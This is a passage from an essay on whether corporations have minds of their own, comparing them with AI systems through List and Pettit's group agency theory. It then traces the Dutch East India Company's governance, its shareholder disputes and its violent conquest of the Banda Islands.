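Now suppose the rule accepts propositions with one supporter. If one director accepts only p, another accepts only q, and the third accepts neither, the board accepts both p and q. It must then accept "p and q", which has no supporters. The rule therefore accepts propositions with no supporters and rejects their negations, which have three. So if all three directors accept p and reject q, the board will reject p but accept "p and q", which is inconsistent. Both possible kinds of rule therefore fail. List's formal proof extends the result to groups of any size.

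Real groups do reach decisions, so they must give something up. Applied to the board, the workable options look like this:

| What the board gives up | What it might do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Talk until the directors' views line up | They may never line up |
| Anonymity | Let the chair decide | The company's view is simply the chair's view |
| Systematicity | Vote on p and q, then deduce the rest | The board may overrule a majority on the conclusion |
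| Completeness | Accept only what every director accepts | With the votes above, it has no view on anything |

Talking can help even if the directors still disagree. If an odd number of directors can be arranged from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand on one side of its opponents, majority voting gives consistent results, because the majority always agrees with the director in the middle, whose own views are consistent. In theory a group could also tolerate contradictions, or refuse to draw conclusions from what it accepts, but List and Pettit don't think either is really feasible.

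How much this supports the idea of a corporate mind depends on which option a company chooses. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly rely on authority. Their directors have the power to keep the organisation consistent, though shareholders can revolt. If one founder decides everything, the theorem gives no reason to look for a mind beyond the founder's. A company that votes on premises and then accepts the conclusion they imply is a much better candidate for having a mind of its own.

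### What the theorem shows about minds

The theorem shows that "the company believes demand will rise" can't in general be shorthand for "most of its directors believe demand will rise", because a consistent company can't always believe what most of its directors believe. List explains this using supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if settling the second also settles the first. A group's judgements as a whole may supervene on its members' judgements as a whole, even though the group's view on each issue does not supervene on the members' views on that issue alone.

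The company still depends on its members. Anyone who knows how the directors judge each question and what procedure they use can work out the board's position. If director A changes her mind about p, the board may decide not to build the ship. The theorem also doesn't show that the company has conscious experience, since a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure.

A group can have a property that none of its members has without having a mind. A board's average height, for example, may not be the height of any director. The board's judgement is more than a statistic because the company acts on it, by ordering the ship and hiring a crew, and uses it as a premise for later decisions. These signs of agency come from the company's behaviour, not from the theorem.

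### Is talk of corporate aims only shorthand?

Individualists, who think that only people act, can accept everything above and still question whether the company itself did anything. Three directors voted and followed a rule for combining their votes, and some employees did as they were told. Velasquez argued that every action still began with a member.

List replies that we can't make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and scholars of international relations often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, he argues, we have a reason to believe that it really has the property, though only a provisional one, because a better theory might do without the property. We believe in electromagnetic fields for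 the same kind of reason.

List doesn't extend this argument to every collection of people. The pedestrians on a street don't form an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. Strikers do act together, but he thinks the agents are still the individual workers.

The case for corporate agents is stronger if we need them to explain what companies do than if they are merely convenient. Suppose a company moves abroad to avoid a new tax. If the finance director had been ill, her deputy might have proposed the same move, and a different board might have approved it. The company would probably have moved without these particular people. An account of what each employee did could omit this fact, even if it were detailed enough that an individualist would consider it a complete explanation. This argument applies only to companies that would act the same way with different people, and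 some companies change course when one person leaves.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who uses experiments to study how human cooperation evolved. We might use an account like his to explain joint action by how individuals align their intentions, without adding a group mind. That would help us understand how companies work, but explaining how the parts coordinate doesn't show that the whole isn't an agent, since a person is an agent even though their neurons also coordinate.

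Another difficulty is that the agent might not be the *company*. In the voting example, the group with a view of its own was a board of three, but a company may also have thousands of employees and shareholders. If a few engineers at Volkswagen had installed the cheating software without telling anybody senior, the intention to cheat would have belonged to them. French's decision structure can link a board to its company, because the board's judgement becomes the company's if the rest of the company treats it as binding. On this view, some corporate scandals are acts of a company and others are acts of people inside one, and we can tell which only from the details of the case.

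### Can a coalition have a goal?

Another objection is that companies are too divided to have goals. The sales department wants more customers, the engineers want a better product, and the executives want bonuses, so an apparent corporate goal may be a temporary compromise among them.

List replies that a group whose members disagree about its direction, even bitterly, can still be an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour. This seems right, since a person with conflicting desires, such as to lose weight and to eat cake, is still an agent.

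But if we accept this reply, agency becomes a matter of degree, and some companies will have little of it. The discursive dilemma gives us a reason to expect this, since a group has to work to keep its judgments consistent, and not every group will. Suppose one committee decides whether demand will rise, another decides whether the company can borrow, and a third decides whether to build the ship. If nobody compares their answers, the company may build a ship that, by its own reckoning, it can't pay for. An economist who tried to predict such a company's behavior by assuming it had a single goal would often be wrong.

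### A board that serves the capital

The voting examples concern a company's beliefs, but the law can also give a company a goal that its members didn't choose. The legal scholar Susan Watson argues in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* that this happened to the English East India Company in 1657, though one passage gives the date as 1654.

Before 1657, members of the company put money into separate funds, each of which ended after a voyage or series of voyages. Several funds could exist at once, with different investors in each. The charter of 1657 required a permanent fund instead. Double-entry bookkeeping helped separate the company from the people who held shares in the fund. The directors controlled the money, and the stockholders could no longer overrule their decisions.

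The directors swore to act in the interests of all the stockholders. But Watson argues that those interests now took the form of capital held by the company, so the board's job was to look after that capital, not to follow the stockholders' instructions. If most stockholders wanted a large payment this year, but the directors thought buying more ships would make the company grow faster, then on Watson's account the directors could buy the ships. She thinks this freedom to plan for the long term made the company's enormous growth possible.

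This is a better example than Goetz's Apple, because the board can pursue the goal against the current shareholders' wishes, and the goal stays the same when the shares change hands. But a fund has no opinions, so human directors still have to decide what is good for it. Watson also accepts that shareholders may remove a board that fails to increase the fund's value, and that they prosper when it grows. So the company's goal and its shareholders' goal will usually coincide.

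Watson calls the English company the first modern corporation. That is debatable, since the Dutch state had locked in the VOC's capital in 1612, 45 years earlier. Her argument about the board's role doesn't depend on which company came first.

Unlike List, Watson considers the company a fiction that works because people treat it as real. But she takes from List and Pettit the idea that a corporate mind may be more or less than the sum of its parts. Employees don't bring everything they know and value to work, and the company can't use what they leave out. For example, an engineer may care about a river near the factory, but if her job is to cut costs and nobody asks her about the river, her concern won't affect what the company does. So a company can behave worse than its members would, even if none of them is especially bad.

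### Responsibility and rights

List uses the likeness between companies and AI to think about who should take the blame when either does harm. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap, and would close it by holding the company responsible as well as its members. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that this supports making companies liable under civil and even criminal law.

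List thinks an agent deserves blame only if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. Wanting somebody to blame isn't enough, so a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does even if nobody else is. He thinks a well-organised company can meet the conditions for blame, for instance through an ethics committee whose judgements affect what the company does. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet them too, though he wrote in 2021 that existing systems might not.

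Even when a company is to blame, its directors and employees are still responsible insofar as they carried out, authorised or designed what it did. List says the same of the people who operate, own or build AI systems. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or a legal representative takes it on. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because such AI is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

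List is more cautious about rights. A university needs to own buildings and employ staff, and society gives it the rights to do so only because this serves people. He thinks companies and AI systems could have derivative rights like these, including legal personhood, without mattering morally for their own sake.

List also points out that people are the parts of a company, whereas they usually only build and operate an AI system. He needed the impossibility theorem to show that a company's views aren't simply its members' views. He doesn't need anything similar for AI, because nobody thinks that a chess program's assessment of a position is the majority opinion of its programmers.

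Groups made up of both humans and AI are a harder case. A conference listed in the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) opened with a talk on whether such a group agent could be blameworthy. The discursive dilemma would also arise for such a group, since it depends only on the pattern of judgements, not on who or what makes them.

### Could a company be conscious?

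None of this requires companies to feel anything. But Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who think minds are entirely physical, should take group consciousness seriously. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and they would probably accept that aliens who behaved much like us were conscious too, even if their bodies were very different. He argues that they should then accept consciousness in group entities whose parts are spread out in space, such as the United States, which processes information, monitors itself, pursues goals and reports on its own condition.

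Schwitzgebel announced a draft of the paper in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), where he left open whether we should accept this conclusion, reject materialism, look for a relevant difference, or become more sceptical about this style of metaphysics. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Kammerer proposed a principle meant to let materialists avoid the conclusion. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seemed ad hoc and might not rule out consciousness in existing groups.

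List gives a different reason to doubt that groups are conscious. He relies on neuroscientific theories, especially integrated information theory, according to which consciousness requires highly integrated information processing with massive, fast feedback, as in a mammal's cortex. Nothing in a company's structure resembles this. His argument fails if the theories are wrong, and he accepts that his claim is empirical rather than conceptual. He allows that a vast population might conceivably be conscious if each person simulated one neuron and something like the internet connected them all.

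### Which kind of mind the comparison needs

The claim that a company has a mind of its own might mean that it is conscious, or that it can act independently of everyone in it. The comparison with AI requires neither. People who worry about AI mostly worry about what it will do, whether or not it feels anything. Requiring complete independence of a company would be unreasonable, since it needs people to sail its ships.

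The comparison works only if a company's judgements and goals guide its behaviour and can differ from those of its members. The theorem shows that judgements can differ in this way, and Watson's history suggests that goals can too, but neither shows how common such differences are. We can attribute a goal to a company, rather than to whoever is in charge, to the extent that the company keeps pursuing it when the people change or when many of them would prefer something else. To apply this test to the VOC, we need to know who chose its directors, who could overrule them, and whether the company changed course when new ones took over.

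## How was the Dutch East India Company built, and who could control it?

Before 1602, Dutch merchants financed trade with Asia one voyage at a time. Investors paid for a fleet, and when it returned, the directors sold its cargo and the investors took their share. DeSeve (2024) points out that investors could hardly communicate with a fleet once it had sailed. But they could refuse to fund the next one, so directors could not ignore them for long.

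The ventures competed with one another, which raised the price of spices in Asia and lowered it at home. The States General also wanted one strong company that could fight the Spanish and Portuguese in Asia, because the Republic was at war with Spain. On 20 March 1602, the States General merged the ventures into the VOC.

### The charter and the chambers

Under the company's charter (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*), nobody else could sail from the Dutch Republic east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan for 21 years, on pain of losing their ships and cargo. The company could also make treaties with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, keep troops, and appoint governors and judges. These powers made it a company-state, a business that also governs territory. *The Rise of the Company-State* traces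 them to a single article of the charter.

*An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) counts the right to wage war among these powers. In Reynders's translation of the charter, the clauses on treaties and troops don't mention that right. But the drafters clearly expected fighting, because another clause covers how to divide captured enemy ships.

The VOC had six branches, called chambers, in Amsterdam, Zeeland, Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen. Each chamber equipped its own ships, hired its own crews and sold the goods that came back. *Negotiating the Asiatic Route*, a study of the Enkhuizen chamber, finds that this division hampered the company throughout its first twenty years.

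A central board of seventeen directors, the Heeren XVII, decided how many ships to send and where. Amsterdam had eight seats, Zeeland had four, and the other chambers had one each. The last seat rotated among the chambers outside Amsterdam, so Amsterdam needed a vote from another chamber for a majority. If the board couldn't agree on something important, the States General decided.

In Asia, a governor-general and his council came to run the company's forts, ships and trade. Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded the second fleet, recommended creating the post when he came home in 1608. He thought the company needed a permanent base and someone living in Asia to take charge, which a series of visiting admirals could not provide.

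The company raised 6,424,588 guilders from subscribers, including 1,143 in Amsterdam and 264 in Zeeland, according to de Jongh's *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (2010), an early version of *Shareholder Activists Avant la Lettre*. World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company* gives 1,143 as the company's total number of investors, but this figure is for Amsterdam alone.

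### Who watched the directors?

The VOC's shareholders had no meeting, no vote and no access to the books. The charter promised them a payment whenever 5 per cent of a return cargo had been sold for cash, and a public audit after ten years, when they could withdraw their capital. Until then, an unhappy shareholder could only sell his shares to somebody else, which left the company's capital and directors in place.

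Trade with Asia did not require such weak shareholders, since members of the English East India Company met, elected their directors every year and could dismiss them early. Gelderblom and colleagues attribute the difference to the parties who negotiated the Dutch charter: the directors of the earlier ventures, who wanted to protect their positions, and the States General, which wanted a company that would fight. De Jongh adds that capital was plentiful, so nobody had to offer investors control to get their money.

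The charter named more than seventy directors, who served for life. When a seat fell vacant, the remaining directors of that chamber proposed three candidates and the province chose one. (Holland passed this choice on to the mayors of its five chamber cities.)

The directors' pay gave them a reason to waste money. Together they received 1 per cent of what it cost to equip the ships and 1 per cent of what the return cargoes earned. If they spent 120,000 guilders on a ship that should have cost 100,000, their commission on it rose from 1,000 guilders to 1,200. Angry shareholders later claimed that the chambers built needlessly large ships for this reason.

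Directors had to own shares, which gave them some interest in the company's profits. But according to Gelderblom and colleagues, Amsterdam's original directors, excluding one who had resigned, held only 517,300 guilders in shares in 1612, about 8 per cent of the company's capital. So for every hundred guilders they diverted to themselves, they lost about eight as shareholders.

The chambers supervised one another better. From 1606 they took turns inspecting each other's accounts, and later the Seventeen had to approve all borrowing. The inspectors were merchants who could see the books, and they had a strong reason to read them because one chamber's debts could become a problem for all the chambers.

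### What the States General wanted

Even in its first years, the VOC seems to have had a goal of its own, since it went on fighting after two prominent directors and a large shareholder left. The directors, Balthasar de Moucheron and Isaac Le Maire, resigned in 1603 and 1605, probably because they thought war was ruining the company's commercial prospects. The shareholder, Pieter Lintgens, was a Baptist who sold his shares because he objected to the fighting on grounds of conscience.

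But pressure from the state is a simpler explanation than a corporate mind. Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that the States General was the directors' main principal, and it wanted war throughout. It gave the admiral of the first expedition secret orders to attack, which he was to open only after passing the Cape. In 1604 and 1605 it repeatedly warned the company to fight harder. The directors responded by billing it for the forts and soldiers, and from 1609 they received an annual subsidy, which reached 300,000 guilders by 1615.

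The States General depended on the VOC's directors for its knowledge of the business, although returning commanders had to report to it and it had to approve the governors the company appointed. The directors were often its own people. As a rule, two or three of Amsterdam's four mayors were also VOC directors, so they were unlikely to insist on an audit of their own board.

The charter's expiry date gave the States General another way to control the company, since it could demand changes before renewing the charter. But a threat not to renew would have been hard to believe, because the Republic relied on the VOC to fight its war in Asia. The state could also make money from renewal. About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* reports that the company paid 1.5 million guilders in 1647 and got a charter that ran until 1672.

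The States General could push the company into a war fairly easily, but it had much less success when it later asked the directors to disclose the company's accounts.

### A year or more for an answer

The Seventeen gave orders to people on the other side of the world. The *Hof van Holland*, which came home in April 1605, made an exceptionally fast round trip of 476 days. Most ships took far longer, over three years on average, because they stayed in Asia to trade and fight. Letters could get home sooner, on the next available ship. But in 1608 and 1609 the company sent out only three small ships, so the directors had few chances to write.

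Suppose news takes eight months each way, about half the *Hof van Holland*'s round trip. A ruler on Java closes his port to the company on 1 January. The Seventeen hear of it in September and spend a month deciding what to do. Their answer arrives the following June. By then the governor-general has paid the ruler, attacked him or gone elsewhere.

The directors' orders could still change things that lasted longer than an exchange of letters. They could replace the governor-general, give up a fort, or send less silver for the next season's purchases, but they could not stop an attack they had just heard about. So they had to rely on general instructions and judge what had happened from reports by the people they were supposed to supervise.

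Jan Pietersz Coen's campaign for a permanent base shows how much control the company's directors, the Seventeen, had from such a distance. Coen, then in charge of the trading post at Bantam and later governor-general, sent them his plan in January 1614. They turned it down because they couldn't afford it. In November 1615 they decided instead to send more silver, buy up more spices, and use the profits to pay for a base later. If the decision took eight months to reach Coen, he waited about two and a half years for it.

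Shipments of silver doubled from 1616, and monthly sales rose from 250,000 guilders that year to more than 600,000 by the end of 1618. In 1619 Coen captured Jacatra. He had not defied his directors by seeking a base, since they had refused him the means and later provided them. But they could control his resources much better than how he used them, because they had no say over the day-to-day conduct of the campaign, which he carried out with great violence.

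### Le Maire and the promise of 1612

The founders expected to pay for each fleet by selling the cargo of an earlier one, so the 6.4 million guilders had to keep returning to Amsterdam as pepper and nutmeg. But the company kept ships in Asia to fight, and those that came home were so worn out that refitting them cost almost as much as buying new ones. By 1609 the war cost more than 400,000 guilders a year, and sales barely covered it.

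The promise to let investors leave after ten years made matters worse. A shareholder who planned to withdraw in 1612 had no reason to pay for a fort that would be useful only afterwards. But new investors wouldn't want to join a company without a secure position in Asia. Matelieff concluded that the company should ignore the deadline and become permanent.

Le Maire heard about this and petitioned Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's highest official, in 1609. De Jongh dates the petition to January, but Gelderblom and colleagues date it to May. Le Maire complained that the company sent out too few ships, borrowed too much and made no discoveries. He objected most to the plan to carry the first ten-year account over into the second, which would deny investors their audit and their chance to withdraw their money.

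He was right about what the charter promised, though he was hardly neutral. De Jongh thinks the company had forced him off the board, probably on suspicion of fraud, and he was secretly discussing a rival French company with King Henri IV.

Van Oldenbarnevelt rejected the petition, and Le Maire turned to the stock market. He and his partners sold shares they didn't own, for later delivery, hoping to buy them for less before they had to deliver them. They also wanted to push the price below face value. At 90 per cent of face value, a shareholder with 1,000 guilders in the company would get 900 by selling, but could hope for 1,000 by withdrawing in 1612. If enough shareholders withdrew, the company would have to close.

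The share price fell from 212 per cent of face value in 1607 to 126 per cent in 1609, but Le Maire's plan failed. The directors persuaded the States of Holland to ban the sale of shares that the seller didn't own. In 1610 they announced the company's first dividend, and the price rose again, which bankrupted several of his partners.

By 1612 the company had awarded dividends of 162.5 per cent. Gelderblom and colleagues think the directors chose this figure to match the original investment plus ten years' interest at 6.25 per cent (100 + 10 × 6.25 = 162.5), so that they could claim to have paid everybody back. But they didn't have the cash, so they offered most of the dividend in spices. Many shareholders refused the spices, and the company dragged out the remaining payments until 1616 or later.

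In July 1612 the States General allowed the company to ignore the deadline, and in November 1613 it excused the directors from presenting accounts. The directors feared that investors would rush to withdraw their money if they saw the accounts. World History Encyclopedia attributes the States General's leniency to "spectacular commercial success", but the financial records suggest otherwise.

The directors also argued that an audit would help their Spanish and English competitors, and that shareholders who wanted to leave could sell their shares on the exchange. They may well have been right about the competitors. But selling shares was a poor substitute for withdrawing capital, because only a withdrawal would have reduced the capital the directors controlled.

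### The protests of 1622

In 1622 the charter was about to expire, and the directors had again failed to produce accounts. The share price had fallen from 250 per cent in 1620 to 165 per cent. A group of shareholders who held almost 40 per cent of the capital began publishing anonymous pamphlets against the directors.

The pamphlets accused directors of selling the company's silk to one another for a third less than merchants would pay, then reselling it to those merchants the same day. Directors also allegedly sold supplies to the company at high prices, spread false rumours about its prospects, and bet on its shares to fall, which would have let them profit from bad news about their own company.

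These accusations came from angry investors, and nobody outside the board could check them properly. But the directors' own replies lend them some support. Although the directors denied abusing their position, they argued that the charter didn't forbid them to trade with the company, and they did not deny trading in its shares. They also pointed out that the VOC served the public as well as its investors, and said an annual audit was difficult because the company had ships in thirty different places in Asia.

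The shareholders had no vote, but they found some leverage by urging people not to invest in a new West India Company, which was trying to raise money for trade and war in the Atlantic. The new company struggled to find subscribers. Investors had held much the same power before 1602, and it worked against the new company because it still needed their money.

The States of Holland sided with the directors. It banned the main pamphlet, offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer, and barred the shareholders from suing. The States General was more sympathetic to the shareholders. It extended the charter in December 1622 and amended it again in March 1623. Directors would now serve limited terms, large shareholders would help to nominate new ones, and the cost of equipping ships would no longer affect directors' pay. A committee of nine large shareholders could attend the Seventeen's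 meetings, read letters from Asia and inspect the warehouses.

The Nine could only advise, so the shareholders asked for them to have votes. Amsterdam would then have had twelve of the twenty-six votes and needed two more for a majority, instead of the one it needed on the existing board. Six of the seven provinces supported the request, but Holland blocked it.

The other reforms also had little effect. In Amsterdam the directors invited only friendly shareholders to choose the city's members of the Nine, and some of the Nine hoped to become directors. City magistrates had to approve directors' sales to the company, but many magistrates were directors themselves. When auditors asked for the books, the Amsterdam directors delayed, ignored the States General's instructions, and finally removed the books in 1624 and declared the matter closed.

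In 1625 the States General needed the company's help with disputes in France and England and stopped pressing for the accounts. Then business improved. The VOC had gained control of the nutmeg and mace trade, dividends became generous, and the shareholders stopped protesting. De Jongh thinks this success is the main reason the directors never faced another revolt on this scale.

One pamphlet proposed that the States General take over the VOC's wars and forts and leave the merchants to trade. This would have changed what kind of company it was. Most of the shareholders' other demands were about who should share in its profits and supervise its directors.

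### Was the modern corporation complete in 1602?

Popular histories often claim that the VOC began with permanent capital and limited liability already in place. Gelderblom and colleagues date the features separately:

| Feature | Date | How the company got it |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable shares | 1602 | The subscription registers included a procedure for transferring them |
| Limited liability for shareholders | 1602 | Earlier trading partnerships had developed similar protection |
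| Permanent capital | 1612 | The States General let the company ignore its ten-year deadline |
| Limited liability for directors | 1623 | Amsterdam's directors rejected creditors' claims on their own property |

Milei's date for limited liability is therefore too early only for the directors.

In bonds from 1621 and early 1622, the company's directors pledged their own persons and goods. Gelderblom and colleagues had once thought that the charter protected directors from all the company's debts, but they changed their minds when they found these bonds. Directors had already faced the threat of prison in 1611, when the Zeeland chamber was late in paying import duties and the province threatened to imprison the chamber's directors for debt.

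This liability limited how much the directors were willing to borrow, so they looked for ways around it. In 1613 they bought insurance that guaranteed 3.2 million guilders of revenue from one fleet. In 1617 they agreed to share responsibility for the chambers' debts, which made larger loans possible. By March 1623 the company owed more than 8 million guilders, enough to bankrupt all the directors.

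Meanwhile, the Zeeland chamber had begun to issue bonds signed by its bookkeepers, without the usual pledge. Creditors in Amsterdam wanted to know who would pay if the company didn't. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors resolved that those who signed the bonds were not personally liable, and that future bonds would make this explicit. A court had held the company, not its directors, responsible for a fraud by its clerks in 1621, and that decision may have encouraged the Amsterdam directors.

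Permanent capital and limited liability each solved a financial problem but also removed a restraint on the directors. Investors who distrusted the directors could no longer withdraw their money, and the directors no longer risked their own property when they borrowed. Lenders could still refuse to lend, but they had less say over the company than owners who could withdraw their money. An organisation can become hard to control in this way even if nobody intends it.

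This explanation is incomplete, because the original charter gave shareholders no vote and directors life terms, and the people who negotiated it benefited from both. There was an alternative, since a 1606 draft charter for the West India Company would have let shareholders elect the directors. The Dutch therefore knew about the problem within four years, but decided not to fix it because the States General wanted to pursue its war and the directors wanted to keep their seats.

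### Private trade and the end of the company

The company's employees in Asia also served their own interests. Many traded on their own account despite the VOC's restrictions on private trade. A buyer on Java, for example, could keep the best pepper for himself, ship it on a company vessel and report a poor harvest. The directors would have needed a year or more to check his story, and their informant might well have been another private trader.

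Distance made this kind of cheating easier, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the pamphlets are right, directors were doing much the same with silk in Amsterdam, near the warehouse. In both places, the people who handled the goods knew more about them than the owners did.

It is hard to say how much private trade contributed to the company's decline. Employees also traded privately in its most profitable years, so private trade can't have been the only cause. The English East India Company gradually overtook the VOC during the eighteenth century, and in a war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 the VOC lost more ships and cargoes than it could afford.

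De Jongh dates the company's bankruptcy to 1795 and finds that its internal organisation had barely changed since the 1620s. French troops helped overthrow the Dutch Republic in the same year. The new government took over the company in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799, leaving the Dutch state with the company's territories and debts.

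## What did the company do in Asia, and is misalignment the right word for it?

The VOC's directors usually judged a war in Asia after it was over, because letters took so long to arrive. But enough of their correspondence survives to compare what they asked for with what their officers did. The conquest of the Banda Islands in 1621 is the best case for this comparison, since the directors had been writing about it for twelve years.

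### Jayakarta becomes Batavia

Jayakarta was a port on Java where the company had a trading post. In 1618 the Dutch began turning the post into a fort, which broke their earlier agreements, according to Mostert (2023) in *Spice War*. The local prince and the English besieged it, and an English fleet of eleven ships came to join them. Jan Pietersz Coen, who was about to take over as governor-general, had only seven ships, so he withdrew to the clove islands of Maluku to gather more. In May 1619 he returned and captured and burned the town. He replaced it with Batavia, now Jakarta, which became the company's headquarters in Asia.

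The directors had left the method to Coen, so the burning of Jayakarta is better evidence of how much harm his instructions allowed than of whether he obeyed them.

### Nutmeg and rice

The Banda Islands are seven small islands two thousand kilometres east of Java. In 1600 they were the only place that produced nutmeg and mace, two spices from the same fruit. According to Loth's *Armed Incidents and Unpaid Bills* (1995), mace sometimes sold in Amsterdam for two or three hundred times its price in Banda.

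The Bandanese had no king. Wealthy traders called orangkaya led the villages and negotiated with foreign merchants, who brought rice from Java and cloth from India. The Portuguese had arrived in the sixteenth century, but they never built a fort there, and they traded on the same terms as the Javanese. Van Ittersum (2016) explains in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* that by then the islanders depended on the spice trade for their living and grew little of their own food.

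The company wanted to be the only buyer of Bandanese nutmeg, because a seller with several buyers can hold out for a better price. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes a treaty of 1616 in which Bandanese representatives promised to sell the company all their nutmeg and not to trade with its European or Asian rivals. But the ships that came for nutmeg also brought food, so keeping the promise would have made the islanders depend on the company for rice as well as money. They went on trading with others, and the company treated this as a breach of contract that justified war.

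### How the directors and Coen decided on conquest

According to *Merchant Kings*, a popular history, Admiral Pieter Verhoef reached Banda in 1609 with orders from the company's directors to win the spice islands by treaty or by force. During the negotiations, Bandanese leaders lured him into an ambush and killed him and more than forty of his men, but the company still built its fort. Coen was in the islands that year as a junior merchant. In November the directors first put their monopoly policy in writing, in instructions to Pieter Both, the first governor-general.

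In May 1612 Both received secret instructions from Hendrik Brouwer, who later became governor-general himself. According to Loth's summary, Brouwer advised Both to cut off the islands' trade with Java, build a fort on Lonthor (the largest island), and kill anybody who resisted. He also recommended destroying some of the nutmeg trees, the islanders' only source of income, because this would be cheaper than attacking their strongholds.

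In 1614 the directors went further and wrote that the company should consider overrunning Banda, killing the leading inhabitants, driving out the rest and bringing in other people to replace them. This was a proposal rather than an order, but it is quite close to what Coen did seven years later.

The company's first attempts were smaller. Governor-General Gerard Reynst attacked the island of Ay in 1615 and had to retreat. Jan Dirkszoon Lam captured it in 1616, and about 400 people drowned trying to escape to the neighbouring island of Run. Lam then obtained the treaty that promised the company all of Banda's nutmeg.

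By then English merchants were trading in the islands too, and the two companies soon fought. In 1619 their governments made peace and agreed that the English should have a third of the spices. Coen was furious. He told the directors in a letter, translated by Loth, that they had been "too hasty", since the English could not claim "a single grain of sand" on Banda's beaches.

On 26 October 1620 Coen wrote to the Seventeen that the company had to conquer Banda completely and populate it with other people. He arrived there with his fleet four months later. His letter could hardly have reached Amsterdam by then, so the directors can't have approved this proposal before he acted on it. He was relying on what they had written earlier, and perhaps on his sense of what they would accept.

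Coen had nearly 2,000 men, including Japanese mercenaries, and they took Lonthor in two days in March 1621. The orangkaya surrendered, gave up their weapons, accepted the company's rule and agreed to sell it their spices. In return, the Dutch promised the islanders personal freedom and the right to practise Islam. But most of the population had fled to the hills, and skirmishes continued. Coen's troops destroyed villages, and in April they tortured captive leaders into confessing to a conspiracy.

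Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* says the company executed 44 orangkaya on suspicion of plotting to kill Coen, though other accounts give 24. Soldiers then searched the island for everyone else. The same source says most of the dead had fled to the mountains, where they died of hunger and hardship. The company deported about 800 others to Batavia.

Coen came home in 1623. Minutes printed in the Dutch magazine De Gids record that the States General thanked him for his services and asked for a written report. Histories of the conquest often mention that the company's directors would have preferred milder methods, but the directors did not punish him. In September 1624, according to a 1943 article in De Gids, the Seventeen accepted his plan for the company's trade in Asia and wanted him to carry it out himself. The article is admiring of Coen, but the directors' decision is not in dispute.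 He began a second term as governor-general in 1627.

### How many people did Banda lose?

A common estimate is that about 15,000 people lived in the Banda Islands before the conquest and about 1,000 remained afterwards. The roughly 14,000 missing people include those the company enslaved or deported and those who escaped by boat, as well as the dead. The Jakarta Post's *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre* (2024) reports that many Bandanese fled before the massacre and that their descendants still live on other islands.

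The historian Hans Straver gives a lower estimate, for Lonthor alone. He thinks 4,500 to 5,000 people lived there, of whom about 2,500 died of famine and disease, 1,700 were enslaved, and 50 to 100 died in the fighting. Coen himself reported about 2,500 deaths. Straver's estimate is closer to the larger one than it looks, because his covers one island and the larger one covers all of them. Both leave little doubt that the company destroyed Bandanese society on the islands.

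The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to Dutch settlers, who had to sell their whole crop to the company. Slaves did most of the work. About 4,000 lived on the islands, and the settlers had to import some 200 more each year to maintain that number. The company also made surviving Bandanese teach the newcomers how to grow nutmeg. By 1681 only about a hundred of the original people were left on the islands.

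### Destroying trees to control the price

A monopolist can sometimes earn more by selling less. Suppose buyers will pay 10 guilders a sack for 100 sacks of cloves, or 25 guilders a sack for 50. Halving the supply raises the seller's revenue from 1,000 guilders to 1,250. Destroying the trees in places the company didn't control also kept cloves away from its competitors.

The company's officers did this on a large scale after a war in the 1650s on Hoamoal, a peninsula near Ambon. They removed most of the clove trees from Hoamoal and the nearby islands, and allowed people to grow cloves only on Ambon and a few adjacent islands. More than 10,000 people had lived on Hoamoal two decades earlier. By the end of the war most had died, fled or become captives, and the company declared the peninsula an "eternal wasteland". Mostert describes how its officers split the remaining inhabitants among households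 on Ambon so that no two brothers lived together.

The policy cut clove production further than the company intended. *Spice War* reports that the Ambon Islands produced a record 2,500 bahar of cloves in 1647 (a bahar was roughly 550 pounds). During and just after the war, production averaged about 640 bahar, less than half of what the company thought the world market needed.

Arnold de Vlaming, the commander who had won the war, suggested planting a million trees in the permitted area. He had heard that wild deer might damage the saplings. If so, he wrote, the company should exterminate the deer, even though they were a useful source of food on islands that had little of it.

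Governor-General Joan Maatsuyker doubted the whole policy. He warned that high prices would encourage other people to look for cloves in new places or plant their own, and that it was "utterly impossible" to prevent this everywhere. He was right in the end. Company fleets searched the islands for unauthorised trees well into the eighteenth century, but in 1770 the French botanist Pierre Poivre's expedition smuggled out some 400 nutmeg and 70 clove saplings.

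### Batavia in 1740

The massacre in Batavia in October 1740 followed a fall in sugar prices and had little to do with a spice monopoly. Many Chinese people lived in and around the city, and many worked in the sugar industry. When prices fell and some of them lost their jobs, the company's government began deporting to Ceylon Chinese people it considered unemployed or suspicious. A rumour spread that the company was throwing the deportees overboard. Groups of Chinese workers took up arms and attacked Dutch posts outside the city.

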